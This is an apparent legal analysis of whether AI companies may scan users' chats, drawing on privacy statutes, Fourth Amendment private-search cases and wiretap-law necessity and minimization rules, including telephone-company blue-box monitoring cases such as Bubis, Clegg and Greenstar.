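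If Pfefferkorn and her allies are right that the SCA covers AI chats, the Act would protect users in other ways. It would bar hackers from getting into the chats, restrict the provider's freedom to disclose them, and generally require the police to get a warrant for their contents. Pfefferkorn finds some evidence that the government accepts that the Act applies. A Homeland Security agent applied for a warrant under the SCA to get a ChatGPT user's records from OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI. She admits that the Homeland Security agent may have copied the wording from his usual template.

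### The private search rule

The Fourth Amendment does not limit a company that searches on its own initiative, but it can limit the police who receive the results. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen, because doing so revealed nothing new. Searching further would have required a separate justification.

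Federal appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when online services find child abuse images by hash matching. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports under federal law. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, wrote that the Center was a government entity or agent and had gone beyond AOL's search.

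The Ninth Circuit went further in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched Wilson's files to images that its employees had viewed before, but no employee had opened the files themselves. The court held that the officer needed a warrant to open them. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), though it upheld the conviction because the police had relied in good faith on the law at the time. It also rejected the argument that Google's terms of service had ended Maher's privacy rights against the government. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed the police to open matched files without a warrant because a match makes it almost certain what a file contains.

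The case for a warrant looks stronger for AI chats, because a classifier's score is only an estimate of what new text means. But if an employee has already read the conversation, the police can argue that reading it again only repeats a private search. The employee in the Florida case had read the woman's chat logs before Anthropic contacted the police. Human review can spare innocent users a visit from an officer, but it also weakens the claim that the officer needed a warrant to read the chat.

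All of this assumes that users have a constitutional privacy interest in their chats, which the Perkins Coie panel called an open question. The panelists argued that they do, because chats can reveal more about a person than the phone location records the Supreme Court protected in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

### If the state orders the scanning

A private company can also become an agent of the government, and its searches must then satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The leading case, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), concerned drug and alcohol tests on railway workers. Federal rules required railways to carry out some tests and allowed them to carry out others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and shown that it wanted access to the results.

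Congress has avoided this problem with child abuse images. Providers must report the material they know about but have no duty to look for it, which has helped courts treat their searches as private. If lawmakers responded to a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge by ordering AI companies to scan every chat for threats, defendants would argue that the companies were acting for the government. A court that agreed would have to decide whether the government could search millions of people it had no reason to suspect. It might allow the search, as the Court in *Skinner* allowed the railway tests for safety, but prosecutors could lose evidence while courts settled the question. A law that only limited scanning would carry much less of this risk because it would not order anyone to search.

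### What remains free

For people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, federal law probably permits nearly all of today's scanning, including later searches of stored chats and human review of flagged ones. This is partly a prediction, because the main rulings concern email, telephones and websites. Providers face more risk in California when they supply another company's chatbot, and anywhere when they use chats in ways they have not disclosed. These risks mostly give them a reason to write clearer terms. A provider with clear terms does not have to show that its scanning is needed, keep irrelevant chats away from its reviewers or publish how many chats the reviewers read.

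## What happened when telephone companies monitored their own customers?

American judges have made private companies justify and limit their monitoring before. In the 1960s and 1970s, telephone companies listened in on their own lines to catch customers who were evading long-distance charges, and some of those customers objected in court. The companies had no warrants and did not need them, but the courts came to expect them to have a reason to suspect the particular customer and to record for no longer than the investigation required.

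### Greenstar

The customers usually used a blue box, a device that imitated the tones the telephone network used to control its switches. *Opinion and Order*, Judge Snyder's 1974 ruling in the case of a Pittsburgh man, describes the method. The caller dialed a toll-free number and then sent a 2,600-cycle-per-second tone down the line. The tone triggered the company's switching equipment and let him bypass the billing system, which registered only the free call.

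AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, responded with a monitoring program called Greenstar. The program tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, according to Lapsley's *News, Updates, and Events*, the website for his history of telephone hacking. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* revealed the recordings in early 1975, also reporting 1.5 million, all sent to New York for analysis. AT&T then admitted to monitoring millions of long-distance calls between 1965 and 1970, according to *Sunday February 2, 1975* (1975), a summary of that day's *New York Times* stories. Its spokesman could not confirm the *Post-Dispatch* figure. He said the company had discovered about 500 fraudulent calls in the five years, and "I don't think we did anything illegal."

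If those numbers are right, AT&T found one fraud for every 3,000 calls it recorded and one for every 66,000 it tapped. The ratios are rough, because the count of frauds comes from the company and the totals for recorded and tapped calls come from journalists and historians. AT&T may have recorded many frauds that it never proved. Even so, a great many of the 1.5 million recordings must have been of people who were paying for their calls.

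It is hard to say whether the spokesman was right about the law. For the first half of the program, the Communications Act of 1934 applied, and some courts had read it to let a telephone company monitor its lines to protect its billing. Title III applied from June 1968 and added a rule against random monitoring. AT&T could have argued that its monitoring was not random because its machines were checking for signs of fraud. The reported cases did not settle the point, because they concerned customers whose lines a company had singled out.

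### The exception Congress wrote

Congress wrote the billing rule from those earlier rulings into Title III as section 2511(2)(a)(i). The current version (U.S. Code, 2023) lets employees of a communications provider intercept, disclose or use a message in the normal course of their work when this is a "necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". The exception covers disclosure as well as listening, so a company that catches a thief can give the evidence to the police.

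But the same clause bars a company that provides voice service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring", except to check mechanical or service quality. Service observing was the industry's term for supervisors listening to a sample of ordinary calls. Two years before the Act, the U.S. Senate (1966) examined telephone companies' practices in hearings for which AT&T answered a written questionnaire. The exhibits included New York Telephone's booklet on the secrecy of communications, *The Codes We Work By*. Greenstar was already running by then, but the public did not learn of it for another eight years.

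A telephone company may therefore listen at random only for quality control. Yet people seem to mind when AI companies review conversations for that purpose. The contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily, who rate samples of ChatGPT's replies, come closer to what the telephone rule allowed than an employee reading random chats to look for crimes would. In 1968, though, checking quality meant finding out whether the line was clear and the operator competent, not using customers' conversations to build a better product.

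### How much a company could record

*Bubis v. United States*, a 1967 Ninth Circuit case decided just before Title III, set the outer limit on this monitoring. Pacific Telephone had been looking for people who used tone devices in Los Angeles. It counted direct calls to information operators in other cities, because a caller with a device would start with one of these calls and then seize the line. Alvin Bubis's number made many of them, some lasting ten minutes, which was unusually long for a number request. The company attached a recorder to his line on about December 20, 1965, and recorded every call in or out until late March, except when the tape ran out, without the knowledge of Bubis or anyone he spoke to.

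In April a company agent told federal prosecutors that some of the conversations "sounded like gambling". A grand jury subpoenaed the tapes, which showed Bubis passing on betting information only on the first three days. The government charged him with passing on that information, not with cheating the telephone company. The trial judge found him guilty, suspended a one-year prison sentence and fined him $2,000.

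The Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction. It accepted that a company with good reason to think a customer is cheating may monitor him as much as the investigation reasonably requires. But Pacific Telephone had ample evidence early on, and the court called the months of recording that followed "unreasonable and unnecessary". Bubis won even though all the evidence at trial came from the first three days, before most of the excessive monitoring. The case also shows how a search for one kind of misuse can turn up another, since the company was investigating stolen long-distance calls and ended up giving the government evidence of gambling.

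Other judges were more accepting of monitoring when the customer was stealing the service. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and some neighboring states, held in 1968 that the old law had never protected calls that people placed illegally. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969), and Justice Fortas dissented. The company in Hanna's case, unlike Pacific Telephone, had recorded only the first part of the calls, but Fortas thought that it too had intercepted more than it needed to detect the fraud.

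*United States v. Clegg* (1975), a Fifth Circuit decision by Judge Gee, gives the fullest account of the rule under Title III. In May 1972 a former employee of Michael Clegg told Southwestern Bell that Clegg might be using a blue box. Billy Hubbard, a security supervisor at the company, attached a device to Clegg's home and business lines that detected blue box calls and printed the date and time of every outgoing call. It detected the first illegal call within a day, and more than 200 over about four months.

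Hubbard had recorded no sound before this point. He then taped only the ringing and opening greetings of 15 to 20 of the blue box calls. The company charged only for answered calls, so to prove a loss it had to show that the calls had gone through. It also had to show who was making them. The greetings showed both, and a jury convicted Clegg of thirteen counts of wire fraud.

On appeal, Gee agreed with Clegg that a company needs some reason to suspect a particular subscriber before monitoring his line. He based this on the ban on random monitoring. But he refused to hold the company to the police standard of probable cause. A tip from a former employee was enough, even though nobody at the company had checked whether he was reliable.

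Clegg also relied on *Bubis*, since Southwestern Bell had kept monitoring him for months after it could have had him arrested. Gee thought the two cases were very different, because Pacific Telephone had recorded whole conversations and Hubbard had recorded almost nothing. Southwestern Bell also had a reason to wait, because the FBI and the telephone companies were trying to arrest blue box users across the country at about the same time, and an early arrest might have warned the boxes' makers. Gee also noted that the statute sets no time limit. A company that records very little can apparently keep monitoring for a long time if it can explain why.

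The ruling gives a private company much more freedom to monitor calls than the police have. Gee wrote that if government agents had recorded even the greetings, they would have violated both the Fourth Amendment and Title III. He also accepted that Hubbard's device logged Clegg's legitimate calls along with the illegal ones, and did not require the company to find a more selective machine.

Engineers sometimes built the limit into the equipment. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Mahoney*, the company's recorder started when it detected the 2,600-cycle tone and switched off after a minute to a minute and a half. By 1978 AT&T was working this way on a large scale, according to the press report *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*. Machines scanned much of the network for signs of a blue box and printed the caller's number. Once AT&T was certain of fraud, it taped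 a small piece of the call as evidence, and it said it recorded calls at no other time.

Later courts mostly followed *Clegg*. In *United States v. Kenneth W. Glanzer* (1975), the Ninth Circuit treated it as enough to reject a blue box user's Fourth Amendment claims. In 1976, the Eighth Circuit also accepted short recordings in *United States v. Harvey*, as did the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Auler*. In *United States v. McLaren* (1997), a federal trial court in Florida asked for a substantial link between the phone a company monitored and the fraud it was investigating.

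So a telephone company had to have a reason to suspect the line, and it could record only about as much as it needed to prove the fraud. These were looser versions of the necessity and minimization duties of a police wiretap. The company decided for itself whether it had met them, without having to go to a judge first, tell the customer afterwards or publish any figures. A court reviewed its conduct only if someone was prosecuted with the recordings. Clegg and Bubis got that review because the government charged them, but the honest callers on the Greenstar tapes had no trial at which to object.

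### What carries over to AI

AI companies rarely need this exception because they can usually rely on another. The telephone cases are more useful as an example of how courts can hold a private company to a standard of restraint, though the example only partly fits AI.

One obstacle is that the ban on random monitoring covers only voice. When Congress extended Title III to electronic messages, it extended the provider's exception to cover them but not the ban. That may be because software has to process data to deliver it, while nobody needs to hear a telephone call to connect it. Even for telephones, the ban was narrow. The court in *United States v. Christman* pointed out that it applied only to companies that serve the public, not to private telephone systems.

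Gee based the need for suspicion on the ban, which doesn't cover typed chats. To require suspicion for those chats, a court would have to find the requirement in the words "necessary incident". It could instead decide that scanning everyone is necessary when the company has no way of knowing whom to suspect. Spoken chats might be different, because OpenAI's classifiers check audio and the ban applies to communications that carry a human voice. A user who talks to ChatGPT could argue that the ban protects her, but she would probably lose, since the ban limits only this exception and OpenAI could rely instead on being a party to the conversation.

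A second difficulty is that the exception in section 2511(2)(a)(i) does not mention protecting the public. A blue box user was stealing from the telephone company, and Gee stressed that the company had a duty to bill everyone who made long-distance calls. Some misuse of AI is similar, such as a criminal running up charges on a stolen login. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb endangers the public without stealing from the provider.

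A provider could reply that scanning does protect its "rights or property", because such a user breaks its terms and exposes it to lawsuits. The argument has some merit, and internet companies have already written a broad version of the telephone companies' power into their contracts. In *United States v. Warshak*, a later case about email, the court noted that the provider's subscriber agreement followed the Ninth Circuit's language in *Bubis* about protecting a company against improper and illegal use of its facilities. But almost any bad behavior by a customer could lead to a lawsuit, so "rights or property" would hardly limit monitoring if that risk were enough.

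The largest difference is in how the company detects misuse. Southwestern Bell could detect a blue box from the tones without understanding what Clegg said, and it listened briefly after the machine had found the fraud. An AI company can detect some kinds of misuse in a similar way. Hundreds of near-identical requests in an hour, or a login from an unusual country, may show that something is wrong before anyone looks at the text. But to detect threats of violence or questions about weapons, the software has to process the content of everyone's chats.

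Telephone companies occasionally had this problem too. In *United States v. Logan*, an informer told General Telephone in 1975 that some customers were using collect calls, in which the person who answers pays, to pass messages without anyone paying. A tone detector would presumably have been no help, since only the messages distinguished these calls from ordinary collect calls. The company recorded the contents of all incoming calls on one line for nine days, and the defendants argued that this went beyond its authority. General Telephone had a tip about that particular line, but an AI company usually has no comparable tip.

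## What would a necessity rule require of AI companies?

Telephone companies needed a reason to suspect a customer before they recorded his calls, but they didn't have to show a judge beforehand that less intrusive methods wouldn't work. The police have to show this every time they apply for a wiretap. AI companies could do the same, but they would have to justify monitoring by kind of harm, because they usually have no suspect.

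### What the police must show

Under the necessity requirement in *§ 2518(1)(c)* of the U.S. Code, investigators must give the judge "a full and complete statement" about the other procedures they have tried or rejected. Under subsection (3)(c), the judge may approve the wiretap only after finding that normal procedures have failed or reasonably appear either unlikely to succeed or too dangerous.

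Investigators give their reasons in an affidavit, a sworn statement submitted to the judge with the application. In *United States v. Garcia* (2000), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, listed the methods an affidavit should cover: surveillance by eye and ear, questioning witnesses, search warrants, informants or undercover agents, and devices that record the numbers of a phone's incoming and outgoing calls. Investigators may skip a method if trying it would plainly be unreasonable.

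In Garcia's case the FBI wanted to know who supplied drugs to John Chavez, the suspected leader of a Denver gang. An officer had watched the gang for three years, and at least two searches had produced too little evidence. Informants could not introduce undercover agents to Chavez. After investigators interviewed one member of the conspiracy, Chavez changed his telephone and pager numbers, which delayed the investigation by three months. The court upheld the wiretaps.

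*Electronic Surveillance*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, warns against stock phrases in wiretap affidavits. An agent may write that crime families deal only with trusted associates, but must also show that the suspects in the case do. The agent should also explain why a wiretap is the method most likely to succeed.

### How strictly courts apply it

Appeals courts have mostly set a low bar for showing necessity, as several rulings quoted by Granick and colleagues show. In *Pacheco* (1974), the Fifth Circuit held that Congress wanted "simply to inform the issuing judge of the difficulties" of conventional methods. In *Alfano* (1988), the Sixth Circuit held that investigators need only give other methods serious consideration and explain to the judge why they think those methods are inadequate. In *Fudge* (2003), the Seventh Circuit said that wiretaps do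 not have to be a last resort, because Congress was trying to prevent their routine use as a first step.

Granick and colleagues conclude that the necessity requirement does more to give investigators a chance to reflect than to limit them. A minority of the commission that reviewed Title III in 1976 also worried that eight years of legal wiretapping had discouraged the police from using older methods.

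Courts sometimes throw out wiretaps, and the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Rice* (2007) illustrates why. The FBI was tapping Shawn Bullitt's phone when it heard him and Reginald Rice discuss the arrival of "a hundred", which an agent took to mean a large quantity of cocaine. Within ten days the government applied to tap Rice's phone too.

The agent, Scott Wenther, wrote that physical surveillance of "the subjects of this investigation" had had limited success, and that members of the organization carried firearms and wore bullet-resistant vests. At a later hearing he testified that nobody had watched Rice and that he had no specific information about whether Rice carried a gun. The trial judge found that he had recklessly misled the issuing judge, and struck the passage.

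Not much remained. Bullitt's informant could not get close to Rice, and there was no sign that the FBI had looked for one who could. Telephone records linked Rice to people with drug histories, but such records could not show more than that. Wenther had also rejected search warrants, interviews, a grand jury and searches of Rice's trash, but for reasons that would apply to any drug dealer. The trial judge concluded that the FBI had used the wiretap as the first step in its investigation of Rice, and he suppressed the evidence. The appeals court agreed, two to one.

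The judges in *Rice* quoted and applied the lenient test from *Alfano*. Under that test, investigators can leave many methods untried, but they must still give truthful reasons that concern the particular suspect.

The Ninth Circuit has enforced this requirement most often. In *United States v. Blackmon* (2001), the FBI's wiretap application was nearly a copy of an earlier one about a different man. The agents stated that their informants knew little about Rodney Blackmon's business, although the informants had known him for over ten years and one had seen him cooking cocaine. Judge Wardlaw dissented, pointing out that the FBI had disclosed most of these facts in the application and that the informants still did not know who Blackmon's suppliers were.

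The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Gonzalez, Inc.* (2005) concerned a bus company the government suspected of smuggling migrants. Agents had investigated its Arizona terminals thoroughly, using about 25,000 hours of video and undercover agents working as drivers. Before applying for a wiretap at its Los Angeles headquarters, they recorded the numbers on the telephone lines there for five days and watched the building briefly. The court held that the work in Arizona could not justify a tap in Los Angeles, because each application must show necessity on its own.

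Courts still enforce the rule in some cases. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Panousopoulos* upheld the suppression of a wiretap on an Arizona county official suspected of bribery. An informant was already meeting the official and recording what he said, and nothing suggested that the official would refuse to meet again. But courts usually uphold wiretaps when agents have investigated substantially beforehand. In *United States v. Chiprez*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished *Blackmon* and *Gonzalez* because the agents had done so and had not left out material facts.

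### From a suspect to a category of harm

An AI company would have trouble with an older decision from the same court, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kalustian* (1975). The FBI suspected Kale Kalustian of running a bookmaking business from a club in Rosemead, California. To justify a wiretap, its agent explained that, in his experience, gamblers keep few records or destroy them when the police arrive. The judges said he had not shown how this case differed from any other gambling case. They wrote that the government was in effect arguing that all gambling conspiracies are "tough to crack," so it could tap any of them. They reversed the convictions.

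A provider that scans everyone can only make the kind of argument that failed in *Kalustian*. It can explain why a type of misuse is hard to detect, but not why a particular user would be hard to detect. A literal necessity rule would therefore forbid nearly all scanning, even for plans to spread a deadly virus, which few lawmakers would want. They could instead keep the ban on stock phrases but allow arguments about categories of harm, as European lawmakers did when they made strict necessity a condition of some scanning by companies.

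The company would then have to give facts specific to its service. For each category, it would have to state how often its model's refusals fail, how it discovered past cases, and whether the model is capable enough to make the harm more likely. A general remark that criminals are hard to detect would not be enough, just as the agent's remarks about gamblers were not.

The company would also have to justify each method separately, because checking a message as it arrives, storing it, searching months of stored messages and having an employee read them are different intrusions. *Gonzalez* is a sensible model for this. For example, showing that the company must check messages in real time would not show that it must keep flagged ones for two years.

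A company would have to monitor for a narrow purpose. In *Blackmon*, the FBI had told the judge that it wanted to identify everyone in the drug organization, which no ordinary method could fully achieve. The Ninth Circuit said that the government could not "manufacture necessity" by setting so broad a goal, and noted that even wiretaps would do little to achieve it. If a necessity rule accepted broad purposes, a company could justify reading every conversation by aiming to detect all misuse.

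Finally, a company should have to show that the scan itself works, with evidence of how much of the harm it finds and how many innocent conversations it flags. Police must have probable cause to believe that a wiretap will capture evidence, but companies have no comparable burden. If the rule required a company to show only that the alternatives fail, the company could then adopt a classifier that also fails.

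### The alternatives to reading chats

The list in *Garcia* tells a judge which methods to ask about. A comparable list for AI companies might contain five:

- **Refusals.** The model declines to help, and nobody needs to learn of the request. This fails when an attacker rephrases the request until it gets through. It also doesn't stop someone who can manage without the model, as the people behind the covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister probably did.
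- **Blocking without storage.** Software stops a dangerous exchange and the company keeps no copy. The software still processes the text, but no employee can read it later. OpenAI's real-time checks already cover business customers whose chats it does not store. Misuse that someone spreads over many sessions can escape this kind of check.
- **Account and payment signals.** Stolen cards, strange login locations and dozens of accounts opened together can reveal organized abuse. Like the telephone records in Rice's case, they show connections and not what anyone said. They reveal nothing about a person who pays with her own card and logs in from home.
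- **Identity checks for risky capabilities.** A company could reserve its most dangerous features for customers it has verified, such as established laboratories. These checks intrude on privacy too, since users must hand over documents, and a stolen login can defeat them.
- **Rate limits.** These slow down an attacker who sends hundreds of versions of the same request. They hardly affect someone who needs only a few good answers.

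### A strong case and a weak one

Scanning conversations for requests for help with biological weapons should pass the necessity test. The harm could be enormous and irreversible. Refusals are the first defense, but attackers sometimes get past them. Payment signals and rate limits would miss an attacker who has an ordinary account and sends few messages. Identity checks could protect specialized features, but they would be hard to apply to a general chatbot that also answers students' questions about viruses.

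The company could also rely on the "too dangerous" part of the test. The Ninth Circuit explained that, in wiretap law, this means officers do not have to use ordinary methods that risk endangering themselves or others. For a company, the danger would come from dropping the scan to test whether weaker safeguards were enough, since an outbreak might be the first sign that they were not.

This argument justifies real-time checks on models that can give meaningful help with such weapons, but not on a small model that provides no more information than a textbook. The case for storing chats is weaker but still reasonable, because some dangerous projects would show only over weeks of messages. But Anthropic has, for a time, not stored chats for some business customers. In *Gonzalez*, the judges faulted agents for not trying informants in Los Angeles after informants had succeeded in Arizona. A regulator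 could likewise ask Anthropic why it must store everyone else's chats. The company might reply that it knows much more about an established business than about an individual who signed up with an email address. That is a fair answer if it can show that the difference affects the risk.

Minor breaches of a company's terms are at the other extreme. A company could enforce rules against sharing accounts, generating fake product reviews or asking for explicit stories without having anyone look through users' conversations for breaches. Login records can reveal a shared account, and rate limits can make it impractical to mass-produce reviews. If the model refuses to write an explicit story, the company has prevented the only thing it wanted to prevent. To check that refusals work, it could write test requests itself or ask for volunteers instead of reading users' chats.

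It is harder to say whether scanning for threats of violence would pass a necessity rule. The woman in the Florida case allegedly told Claude of a plan, so a refusal would have achieved little, and the reports don't suggest that her account or payments looked unusual. If the rule required only that the alternatives be inadequate, scanning would pass easily. But it may not work well, because many people write violent things in anger and do nothing. A company would need to know how many of its flags concerned real danger, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish that number.

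### Whether a list of serious harms would last

Lawmakers could avoid some of these arguments by listing the harms that justify scanning, as Congress listed the crimes that justify a wiretap. But the history of that list is discouraging. In 1968 it had 24 categories, nearly all clearly linked to national security or organized crime. Congress had amended it 31 times by 2018, according to Granick and colleagues. By then it covered mail fraud, obscenity, failure to appear in court, theft of medical products and false statements in passport applications. The list does not apply when federal investigators intercept email or other text.

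Some of this growth was reasonable, since Congress could hardly have listed computer fraud in 1968. The additions also explain less of the wiretapping than their number suggests, because police have done most of it under a broad entry for drug offenses that was there almost from the start. Drug offenses were a close second to gambling in 1969, and since 1987 they have accounted for roughly 50 to 80 percent of orders and applications. For AI, the wording of the first list may therefore matter more than later amendments. An entry as broad as "illicit activity", which OpenAI's usage policies cover, would make the other entries pointless.

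A list for AI would be under more pressure to grow than the wiretap list. Officers have to run each wiretap and listen to it, so police spend time whenever they use a new offense on the list. An AI company's software already processes every message, so looking for one more kind of misuse takes very little extra work. After a public disaster like the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, people would demand new categories, and those demands would be hard to argue against.

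Much would depend on who controlled the list of conduct that could justify monitoring. Congress has to pass a law to add an offense to the wiretap list, while a company can change its usage policy at any time. Lawmakers could also make each entry expire after a few years unless they renewed it on fresh evidence, much as a wiretap order expires after thirty days.

They would also have to decide what happens when a scan for a listed harm turns up something else. For wiretaps, the U.S. Department of Justice tells agents who overhear an unlisted offense to report it to the prosecutor, who should inform the court and seek approval to keep intercepting such conversations. Without a rule like this, a company could justify its scan by citing biological weapons and then use the results to punish people for sharing passwords.

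### Misuse that shows only in the text

AI companies have a serious objection to a necessity rule. Ordinary police methods work because most crimes leave traces outside the telephone, such as drugs, money or witnesses, but misuse of a chatbot may leave no trace except the chat until someone gets hurt. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a drug, and only the rest of the conversation would show the difference. If the chat is the only evidence, the alternatives to monitoring will fail for every harm that matters, and the necessity statement will become a formality.

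The paperwork could also do damage. AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out the protections a more dangerous model needs before release, and monitoring is one of them. A regulator who rejected a category of scanning might remove a safeguard that the company had relied on when it decided to release the model. When a judge refuses a wiretap, the police lose one source of evidence in one case, but a company that stopped scanning for a type of harm would stop for all its users. Criminals could read a public list of scanning categories and move to whatever it left out. Companies also sometimes find kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to list.

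A sensible necessity rule would usually allow automated checks for grave harms that can be detected only from the text of messages. It would have more effect on what the company does afterwards, such as how long it keeps the messages, whether it searches them again and whether it uses them for other purposes, because the company often has alternatives at that stage.

A company can also check the claim that only the text reveals misuse. It could work out how many of the accounts it banned last year it would have caught from account signals, or stopped by blocking alone. A detective can't rerun an investigation without the wiretap, but a company with good records can come close. Regulators could compare companies too. In *Kalustian*, the Ninth Circuit noted that California's police were not allowed to use wiretaps under state law but still convicted gamblers. If one provider kept fraud under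 control without storing chats, its competitors would have to explain why they could not.

The safety frameworks carry less weight, because the companies wrote them. A company that chose scanning as a safeguard can't cite its own choice as proof that nothing else would work. But a framework that describes the threat and reports tests of each safeguard makes the rule easier to follow, because the company has already written most of its necessity statement.

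The point about unforeseen misuse is harder to answer. A company could remove names from a small sample of chats and examine them for new kinds of abuse, but this closely resembles the random monitoring that Congress barred telephone companies from doing except for quality control. It could instead rely on reports from victims and outside researchers, but it would probably learn of new schemes later. Supporters of a strict necessity rule should admit that it would let some misuse go undetected for longer.

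Secrecy is easier to arrange, because a company could give a regulator the sensitive parts of its statement in confidence, just as judges consider wiretap applications without telling the suspect. But a confidential statement can easily be wrong, and outsiders would struggle to challenge it. In Rice's case, the truth about the surveillance came out because the agent had to testify at a hearing. Users would have no such hearing, so the regulator would need the power to question the company's staff and check the statement against its records.

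## What would a minimization rule require of AI companies?

Once a judge finds a wiretap necessary, the police can listen to a suspect's telephone, but they also hear his mother, his dentist and people who have dialed the wrong number. Section 2518(5) of Title III requires every wiretap order to tell the agents to run the tap "in such a way as to minimize the interception" of conversations the order does not cover. Congress didn't define the duty any further, so judges and prosecutors have had to work out what it means. AI companies take in far more innocent conversation than any wiretap, and a minimization rule would limit what they do with it.

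### How agents minimize a telephone call

In November 2007 the FBI began tapping the phone of Craig Drimal, a suspect in an insider-trading case. Judge Sullivan's *United States v. Zvi Goffer* (2011) quotes the instructions that a prosecutor gave the agents. An agent could listen to the start of each call to find out whether it concerned the crimes under investigation, taking no more than a few minutes. If it didn't, he had to turn the machine off, though he could check back now and then in case the talk had turned to crime. If the calls with a particular person always proved innocent over several days or weeks, the agents had to stop both recording and spot-checking them. They also had to stop listening to personal calls between husband and wife.

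Officers typically wait between thirty seconds and two minutes before they listen again, according to Judge Gould's Ninth Circuit opinion in *United States v. McGuire* (2002). Civilians can also do the listening. In *United States v. López*, civilian contractors monitored about 1,700 calls and did the minimizing.

Agents can also limit a wiretap to certain hours. The Office of Justice Programs, a branch of the Justice Department, calls this extrinsic minimization. If a bookmaker takes bets only in the afternoon, agents can choose not to monitor his line in the morning. Drug dealers keep less regular hours, so agents have to judge their calls one by one, which is intrinsic minimization.

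### How much listening is reasonable

The leading case on how hard agents must try to minimize is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scott v. United States* (1978). In January 1970, federal agents tapped a Washington, D.C., telephone registered to a woman who lived with one of nine people they suspected of importing and selling narcotics. The agents knew the order required them to limit how much they listened to calls they weren't entitled to hear, but they listened to virtually every call for a month. About 40 percent of the calls concerned narcotics.

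The trial judge asked the agent in charge, Glennon Cooper, what he had done to limit the listening. Cooper could name only one occasion, when the agents discovered they were connected to the wrong line and stopped. The judge suppressed all the recordings, and the appeals court reversed him. He then suppressed them again because the agents had known about the duty to limit their listening and made no attempt to comply. The appeals court reversed him a second time.

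The Supreme Court sided with the government, seven to two. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a judge must assess the agents' actions by the facts they had at the time, whatever their motives. Under that test, reasonable agents could have listened to nearly everything on Jenkins's phone. Many of the irrelevant calls were wrong numbers, calls to people who were out, or calls to a recorded weather message that lasted less than 90 seconds. Others were too ambiguous to classify before they ended. That left seven calls between Jenkins and her mother, and in some of these the mother seemed to know about the conspiracy.

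Rehnquist also listed circumstances that change how much listening is reasonable. Agents may listen to more calls when they are investigating a large conspiracy, and in the early days of a tap, before they have learned which kinds of call are innocent. They may listen to fewer on a public telephone that one suspect uses. The share of irrelevant calls may help a judge decide whether the listening was reasonable, but it is not a sure guide.

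Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, thought the majority had gutted the requirement. A government lawyer had prepared the analysis of the calls afterwards, using categories the agents had not used while they listened. Brennan objected that Congress had ordered the agents to try to minimize, and the Court was accepting a guess about what they would have done if they had tried. Nobody could know how many fewer calls they would have listened to if they had made an honest effort.

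His objection applies even more strongly to companies. Under Rehnquist's test, a company that had never thought about minimization could scan and store everything, then have its lawyers explain why each step had turned out to be reasonable. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to write down their limits in advance, but they would also have to make those limits binding. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit refused to suppress wiretap evidence even though agents had not followed the prescribed minimization procedures, because they had still taken reasonable measures.

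### Calls the agents should not have heard

Agents sometimes lose minimization challenges, as they did in Richard North's case. In May 2009 Texas troopers stopped North on his way from Houston to Jackson, Mississippi, where federal agents expected him to deliver cocaine. The troopers searched his car, found nothing and released him after three hours. He then called a friend while an agent in Louisiana listened. For about fifty minutes North talked about a concert and complained that the police had racially profiled him. Roughly an hour into the call, he revealed that the cocaine was still hidden in the car.

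In *United States v. Richard North* (2013), the Fifth Circuit threw out the evidence from that call. The government said the agents had stopped listening eight times, for a little over six minutes in all, but the judges found nothing in the record to support even this. Because the friend was not part of the conspiracy, the agents should have stopped listening and checked back briefly from time to time. The court accepted that such checks might have missed the confession or caught it a few minutes late.

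Rick Renzi, a former Arizona congressman, won more than North did. According to *United States v. Renzi*, the government knew of a law firm that represented him before it began wiretapping his phone. Its agents still recorded his calls with his lawyers, and Sullivan notes that they mishandled 40 of 52 such conversations. Prosecutors admitted mistakes and asked the court to exclude only the improper recordings. Judge David Bury excluded everything from the wiretap, as Roll Call's *Judge Throws Out Wiretaps in Renzi Case* (2010) reports.

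Drimal hoped for the same result. Over 60 days, 26 agents had monitored more than 1,000 of his calls, including about 180 with his wife, Arlene. None of those 180 produced evidence against him, and Sullivan found that the agents had mishandled eight. In the worst case, an agent listened to almost four minutes of an intimate discussion about the couple's marriage, then to all of the short call that followed. He also listened to a 52-second message in which Arlene Drimal talked about intimate aspects of the relationship. The agent could not give a credible explanation, and Sullivan called the failure to minimize "disgraceful".

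The judge still admitted the wiretap. The worst lapses came early, and the agents had since learned to stop monitoring marital calls within ten seconds. He found that mishandling eight calls out of more than 1,000 was not a pervasive disregard of the rules. Drimal pointed out that the prosecutors had never meant to use the marital calls, so excluding only those would be no punishment. The judge's rebuke did lead the U.S. Attorney's Office to set up a committee to review how it supervised wiretaps.

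Arlene Drimal then sued sixteen agents. In *Drimal v. Makol* (2015), the Second Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss her complaint because it did not explain how each agent had failed to minimize, but allowed her to file a revised one. The court rejected the government's argument that agents are always allowed to listen for less than two minutes. Two minutes might be too short to make sense of a call in a sprawling drug case, but these agents could tell within seconds that a husband and wife were discussing private matters.

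### Collecting text first and sorting it later

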